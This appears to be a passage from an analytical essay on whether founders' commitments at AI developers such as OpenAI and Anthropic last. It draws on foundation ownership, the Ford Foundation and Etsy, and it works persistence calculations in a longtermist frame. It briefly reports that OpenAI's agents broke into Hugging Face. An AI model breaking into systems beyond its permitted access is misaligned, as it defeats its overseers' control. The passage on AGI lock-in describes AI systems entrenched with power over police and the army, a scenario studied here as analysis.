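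The survival of these companies is also evidence that their founders' purpose survived, because that purpose was usually to preserve the company, which is the most important goal in most of the foundations' charters. OpenAI's nonprofit has a purpose that could require the opposite. Under the stop-and-assist clause, it might have to give up its own project to help a rival, and preserving the company would then go against its purpose. The Danish record is good evidence that a foundation can hold on to a company for generations, but it provides little evidence about whether a foundation would give up its company if its purpose required it.

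Fried and Reiter nevertheless underrate this history. In an abstract that LexBlog reproduces, they write that companies had let "self-appointed mission guardians" override investors only once before, at Ben & Jerry's. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk looks like another example, since anyone can buy its shares but a foundation controls most of the votes. In late 2025 the foundation used that power to replace the chair and most of the board because the company was losing ground to competitors. Investors could hardly object to making the company more competitive. A foundation that wanted to slow its company down would meet much more resistance.

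*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews evidence from several countries, concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable but needs a climate of good governance "that cannot be taken for granted". According to research cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers is a useful safeguard. OpenAI has little such separation, because its foundation and company boards still have mostly the same members.

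### The Ford Foundation and Etsy

The Ford Foundation shows that a broad purpose can outlive the founding family's influence. Edsel Ford, son of the car maker Henry Ford, set it up in 1936 for "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". It also helped the family avoid estate taxes that might have forced them to sell the car company. The foundation received most of the company's shares as non-voting stock, while the family kept the voting shares.

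In its first years the foundation gave mainly to causes in Michigan, such as the Henry Ford Hospital. Around 1950 it turned to world peace, democracy and education. Henry Ford II, the founder's son, was chairing the trustees, so the family helped begin the change that later disappointed it. The foundation started selling its shares in the car company in 1956 and sold the last of them in 1974. Two years later Henry Ford II resigned as a trustee. He called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that its work seemed to show little recognition of this.

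The foundation had not broken its charter, which had never mentioned capitalism. The family's views on capitalism were private, and later trustees had no duty to share them. But the family still controls the Ford Motor Company through a special class of shares. Family control, which the founders built into the voting rules, has lasted 90 years, while the aim they left to their successors' judgement had faded within 40. OpenAI's founders also left most of their aims to judgement, since "benefits all of humanity" is about as broad as "the public welfare".

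Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods that began in 2005, gave up a social commitment much faster. B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses how companies treat workers, communities and the environment, certified it in 2012. Etsy listed its shares in April 2015. In May 2017, after disappointing results, a hedge fund with about 2 percent of the shares publicly demanded changes. Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut about a fifth of its jobs over the next few months. That November, two years and seven months after listing, it announced that it would let its certification lapse.

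To stay certified, Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation, which at the time required approval from the holders of two-thirds of its shares. Its new chief executive considered this too complicated for a listed company. The episode resembles amoral drift, because Etsy changed course under the threat of a takeover or investor revolt, without an actual bid. But Etsy had also let its costs grow faster than its sales, and any board might have made cuts. Etsy also kept some of its social aims, and in 2019 it began to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries. The certification was not strictly a founding promise, since Etsy obtained it after its founder had left.

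Nobody seems to have followed a large sample of public benefit corporations to see how many drift from their purpose, and how soon. Without such a study, it is hard to tell whether Etsy would have done better if it had agreed to become one.

### How closely AI developers resemble these organisations

AI developers differ most from older foundation-owned companies in their need for capital. Thomsen and colleagues note that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own profits, because foundations are reluctant to dilute their stakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars they have not yet earned. OpenAI has partly avoided the problem by separating the Foundation's right to appoint directors from its financial stake, but it still has to keep investors willing to fund it. Another difference is that a Danish founder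 typically gives a foundation a proven business, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit came first and then had to find the money to build one.

AI developers have also grown far larger than the Stanford companies, which had a median of about 40 employees. In a company that small, a founder can interview every recruit. OpenAI has thousands of employees, most of whom arrived after the crisis of 2023, so if imprinting depends on older staff teaching newer ones, it has had little time to work there.

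The records of the Danish companies and the Ford Foundation cover generations, so they are poor guides to the next few years of AI developers, which have short histories. The Stanford companies are closer in age. They were typically about six years old, roughly as old as Anthropic is now, and more than half of those with turnover figures had already changed their founder's model.

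## Does influence over today's developers last long enough to affect the long-term future?

Longtermism is the view that people should choose their actions mainly for their effects on the far future. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, counts anything more than a thousand years away as far. DeepMind, the oldest of the AI developers that began with a promise to humanity, dates only from 2010, so it may seem odd for longtermists to care what the people who run such companies believe. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

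1. A few companies build the most capable AI systems.
2. The people who lead those companies will make, or strongly influence, the main decisions about how to use AGI.
3. Some of those decisions may fix values or institutions for a very long time.
4. Other people can change what those leaders care about now.
5. The change will last until the leaders make the decisions.

If all five steps are right, a modest effort to change a few minds could matter more than almost anything else a person could do. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) supports the first three. It compares AI companies to an employer who hires the future workforce for all of humanity and can choose from a wider range of personalities than people have ever had. Forethought estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be.

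Leaders do change their minds, which makes the fourth step plausible but the fifth doubtful. Demis Hassabis came to accept military work after reportedly negotiating a ban on it, and Sam Altman dropped the profit caps two years after praising them to the Senate. If one person persuades a leader today, someone else could persuade that leader of the opposite next year.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

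MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to estimate what an influence is worth. Suppose that an event brings about some state of affairs. Let T be how long that state lasts, ΔT the extra time that the event added, and ΔV the extra value. Then

significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

and multiplying the three gives ΔV. Contingency is 1 if the state would never have existed without the event, and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway.

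An influence can last for years without affecting the decision that matters most. For example, suppose campaigners persuade an AI company to let outsiders test every new model, and the company does so for ten years. Without the campaign, the company would have started four years later, when its insurers demanded it. The persistence is ten years, and the contingency is 0.4 because four of those ten years depended on the campaign. If the tests catch one disastrous model in year three, and catching it is worth 100 on some scale, the significance is 100 spread over the four added years, or 25 a year, and 25 × 10 × 0.4 = 100. The campaign adds nothing if the disastrous model appears in year eight, when the company would have been testing anyway, or in year twelve, when the tests have stopped.

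### Events that cancel an influence

Tarsney works out how much an effect is worth if something could cancel it at any time. He imagines an effort to put the world into some better state a thousand years from now. Two kinds of event can later make the effort irrelevant. One ends the better state, and the other would have brought it about even if the effort had failed. Something similar could happen much sooner at an AI company that promises to let elected governments decide how it uses AGI. A later board might drop the promise, or a new law might impose the same rule on every developer. Either way, it would no longer matter whether the company had made the promise.

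Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at a constant rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The value of the effort is then

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where p is how much the effort raises the chance of reaching the better state, and v(t) is how much better that state is than the alternative at time t.

Tarsney uses this to compare $1 million spent on reducing the risk of human extinction with $1 million spent on public health in poor countries. If humanity eventually settles other stars, v grows enormously, and reducing extinction risk does more good as long as r is below about 0.000135, or one cancelling event in 7,400 years. If people stay in the solar system, r has to be below about one event in 83 million years for the same to be true. He chose cautious figures, and with more generous ones the second limit rises to 0.006,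 or about one event in 170 years. He suspects that efforts to change values or reform institutions do less good than efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can more easily undo them or achieve the same thing themselves.

A commitment that depends on people at a company could not last that long. If they had a 10 percent chance of dropping it each year, r would be about 0.105, nearly 800 times the limit of 0.000135. The longtermist case for influencing AI developers therefore depends on some decision turning a short-lived commitment into something far more durable.

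### How AGI could preserve a set of goals

Forethought, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how AGI could make a constitution last. Suppose a government or company has become too powerful for anyone to challenge and wants to preserve a particular constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives the AGI enough power over the police and the army to do so. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As newer systems take over, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still follow the constitution. Two rival powers could preserve a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

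Such an institution would not die or forget, so r could become extremely small. People would need to keep their commitment only until they had set the institution up. Leaders could even secure lasting influence before AGI, through what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". If they were almost certain to hold power for ten years, they might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then those twenty to secure another forty.

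Having an AGI enforce a commitment would work only if people could give it a goal and be sure it kept that goal. They can't reliably do so yet, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The AGI would also enforce the commitment as it stood at the handover, even if the company had by then reduced a promise to humanity to a rule about safety reviews.

A company's values might also pass into its AI systems gradually. MacAskill and Davidson note that each generation of AI will help develop the next, that people will come to expect AI to keep behaving as it has, and that employees resist changing what they are used to. A manager who decides this year how honest a model should be could therefore affect models released long after she has left.

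### How likely is the influence to last?

Let h be the chance of losing a commitment in any one year. The chance that it survives t years is (1 − h)^t.

| Chance of loss each year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |

The Stanford study of Silicon Valley start-ups gives a rough idea of h, the share of commitments lost each year. If 44 percent of companies keep their founder's employment model for six years, an average of about 13 percent of the remaining companies drop it each year. However, a promise to the public may be more or less durable than a way of managing staff.

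A commitment has to do more than survive to affect the long-term future. Suppose that it has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years, that the company has a 30 percent chance of still mattering by then, and that the influence has a 50 percent chance of still making a difference to the decision. The chance of all three is 0.59 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 9 percent. If the decision is twenty years away, and the commitment has the same 59 percent chance of surviving each five-year period, the chance falls to under 2 percent with the other figures unchanged. These figures cut the expected value of the influence by a factor of 10 to 50. They do not refute the longtermist argument, because even a 2 percent chance would be worth a great deal if the decision really did shape the next thousand years.

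This multiplication is valid only if each figure is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions are met. MacAskill and colleagues give a similar warning about their own three factors, since the average of a product is not usually the product of the averages. At an AI company, the factors probably affect one another, because a company that gives up revenue to keep a promise may fall behind. Suppose the company's chance of still mattering is 30 percent overall, but only 20 percent if it keeps its commitment. The chance of success then falls from 9 to 6 percent. On these figures, about three in five similar companies that still mattered after five years would have dropped the commitment. Keeping a commitment could also help a company, since Anthropic gained users and pleased its staff when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

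### Why a constant rate misleads

Nobody knows the value of h, and using an average understates the chance that a commitment will last. Suppose that a commitment is equally likely to be robust, with a 3 percent chance of loss each year, or fragile, with a 30 percent chance. At the average rate of 16.5 percent, it would have only a 3 percent chance of lasting 20 years. But a robust commitment has a 54 percent chance of lasting that long and a fragile one has almost none, so the overall chance is about 27 percent. Tarsney makes the same point about r. The longer an effect has lasted, the more likely it is that the rate was low.

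The risk that a developer weakens or drops a commitment also varies from year to year, because such changes cluster. OpenAI weakened its founding structure mainly in its 2019 and 2025 restructurings, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in the same month as a large funding round and its confrontation with the Pentagon.

Suppose the chance of losing a commitment is 2 percent in a quiet year and 40 percent in a year with a crisis. The commitment would have a 50 percent chance of surviving ten years that included one crisis (0.98⁹ × 0.6), but only a 36 percent chance of surviving two years that each had one (0.6²). The number of crises before the decision would matter more than the number of years. An estimate of h from a quiet period would also be too low for a year in which the company runs short of money.

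### If AGI comes soon

People who expect AGI within a few years can accept that commitments fade and still think influence is worthwhile, because it does not have to last long. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading US companies will very likely build transformative AI first. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken them. By 2045, China is about as likely as the United States to be ahead.

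Two of the factors in the calculation therefore shrink over time. Suppose that a company leading in December 2026 has an 80 percent chance of still mattering at the end of 2027, 30 percent in 2035 and 10 percent in 2045. If h is 10 percent and the influence again has a 50 percent chance of making a difference, the chance of affecting the decision is 36 percent in 2027, 6 percent in 2035 and 0.7 percent in 2045. If Shane Legg was right in November 2026 that "minimal AGI" will probably arrive before 2028, the 2027 figure is the most relevant.

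But a short wait also leaves little time to gain influence. An outsider who begins in December 2026 is unlikely to change a chief executive's values within a year, so this reasoning mostly applies to people whom the leaders already trust. A rapid approach to AGI could also bring several crices in quick succession. Forethought concludes that efforts to improve the future, apart from preventing AI from seizing power, probably achieve most if AGI is more than ten years away. Over that long, however, the people trying to exert influence also have to keep their own commitments, and Forethought acknowledges that a movement may lose its resources or drift in its values.

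### Pressure at the decisive moment

A commitment might last until the year of the decision and then fail because so much is at stake. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports Hassabis's warning that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions as the world nears superhuman AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the company's weaker promise to pause by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts his logic and argues that this makes the change more worrying, because the company gave up its promise without anyone having to lie or force it.

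The calculation above leaves out the chance that a company will break a surviving commitment when the decision comes. If the company has a 40 percent chance of keeping it, the chance of success after five years falls from 9 percent to less than 4 percent.

MacAskill and Davidson consider a similar objection, that competition will override whatever character a company chooses for its AI. They think it has some force but expect companies to keep considerable freedom. AI companies with quite different cultures already succeed. At the crucial time, one company may be so far ahead that it faces little competition, or AI may be advancing too quickly for a company to lose out by making slightly less profitable choices. Some important choices barely reduce profit. For example, constitutional crises are too rare for an AI's behaviour in them to affect sales.

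If MacAskill and Davidson are right, commitments that cost a company little are much more likely to survive than expensive ones. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival could cost it most of its value, so anyone relying on that promise has reason to be discouraged. The prospects are better for a commitment to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, which costs a developer little in the market. But MacAskill and Davidson also expect people in power to make demands about how AI behaves once it is capable enough to threaten them. Anthropic found in 2026 that a commitment with no market cost can become very expensive when a government objects to it.

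### Persuasion compared with law

Campaigners who doubt that leaders will stay persuaded could try to change the law instead. Forethought's example of lasting influence is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have survived in modified but recognisable form since the eighteenth century. If the United States is first to build superintelligence, and AGI-enforced institutions adopt those values, its founders will have shaped the very long-term future.

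Laws usually last longer than company rules but are harder to obtain. Suppose campaigners have a 20 percent chance of persuading a company's leaders to adopt a rule, which then has a 10 percent chance of disappearing each year. They have only a 5 percent chance of getting the same rule into law, but it then has only a 3 percent chance of disappearing each year. After five years, the chance that the rule was adopted and is still in force is 12 percent through persuasion and 4 percent through law. Law gives the higher chance only after about 19 years.

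However, a law can cover every developer in a country, so it does not matter which of them is ahead. If the company the campaigners persuade has a 30 percent chance of still mattering after five years, their 12 percent falls to 3.5 percent, slightly less than they would get from a law covering whichever company was leading. The law loses this advantage if the leading developer is abroad or if nobody enforces it.

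Some legal arrangements are easier to end than others. Musk could end xAI's legal commitment to a public benefit himself, while OpenAI needs California's consent to leave its 2025 agreement with the state.

A rule that lasts can also become a bad rule. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* summarises MacAskill's suggestion that people follow the US Constitutional Convention's example and fix a process for making decisions, rather than the outcome. He would also prefer several democracies to write an AI's constitution together, since any one might become authoritarian but they are unlikely all to do so. Developers may well find it easier to keep a promise about who will decide than one about what will be decided. OpenAI's early promise to share its research, for instance, became harder to defend as its founders came to see open publication as risky.

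### Influence with the opposite effect

The most worrying possibility is that influence lasts but makes things worse. OpenAI's founders started the company because they did not want Google to build AGI first. Some of their colleagues later founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Fortune calls Anthropic's own commercial success "profoundly ironic". Three companies are now racing where there might have been one or two, and each cites the others as a reason not to slow down.

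Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, blaming the laboratories: "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." Anthropic hoped to start a different kind of race, in which its safety practices would push rivals to improve theirs. Other developers did adopt similar safety frameworks, but *Two Anthropics* (2026) points out that this does not prove Anthropic was the cause, since regulators were also putting pressure on all of them.

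How much blame or credit Anthropic's founders deserve depends on what would have happened without them. If other well-funded laboratories would have appeared within a year or two anyway, the founders did little to speed up the AI race. But by the same reasoning, some other company might have published the first safety framework. Treating the race as inevitable and the safety frameworks as Anthropic's achievement is consistent only if there is reason to think the next laboratory would have been less careful. There may be, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and most people who start a technology company don't have that motive.

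The estimate of 9 percent is based on the assumption that an influence which makes a difference makes things better. If it instead has a 60 percent chance of improving the decision and a 40 percent chance of making it worse by the same amount, the harms offset most of the benefits. The expected benefit falls to a fifth, equivalent to a less than 2 percent chance of improving the decision. If harm is more likely than benefit, it would be better for the influence to fade quickly.

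The OpenAI Charter and Anthropic's founders both said that a developer that cares about safety has to be at the frontier. Both companies still act on this belief, and it has outlasted many of their more specific promises. If Tegmark is right about the race, it would have been better if those promises had lasted instead.
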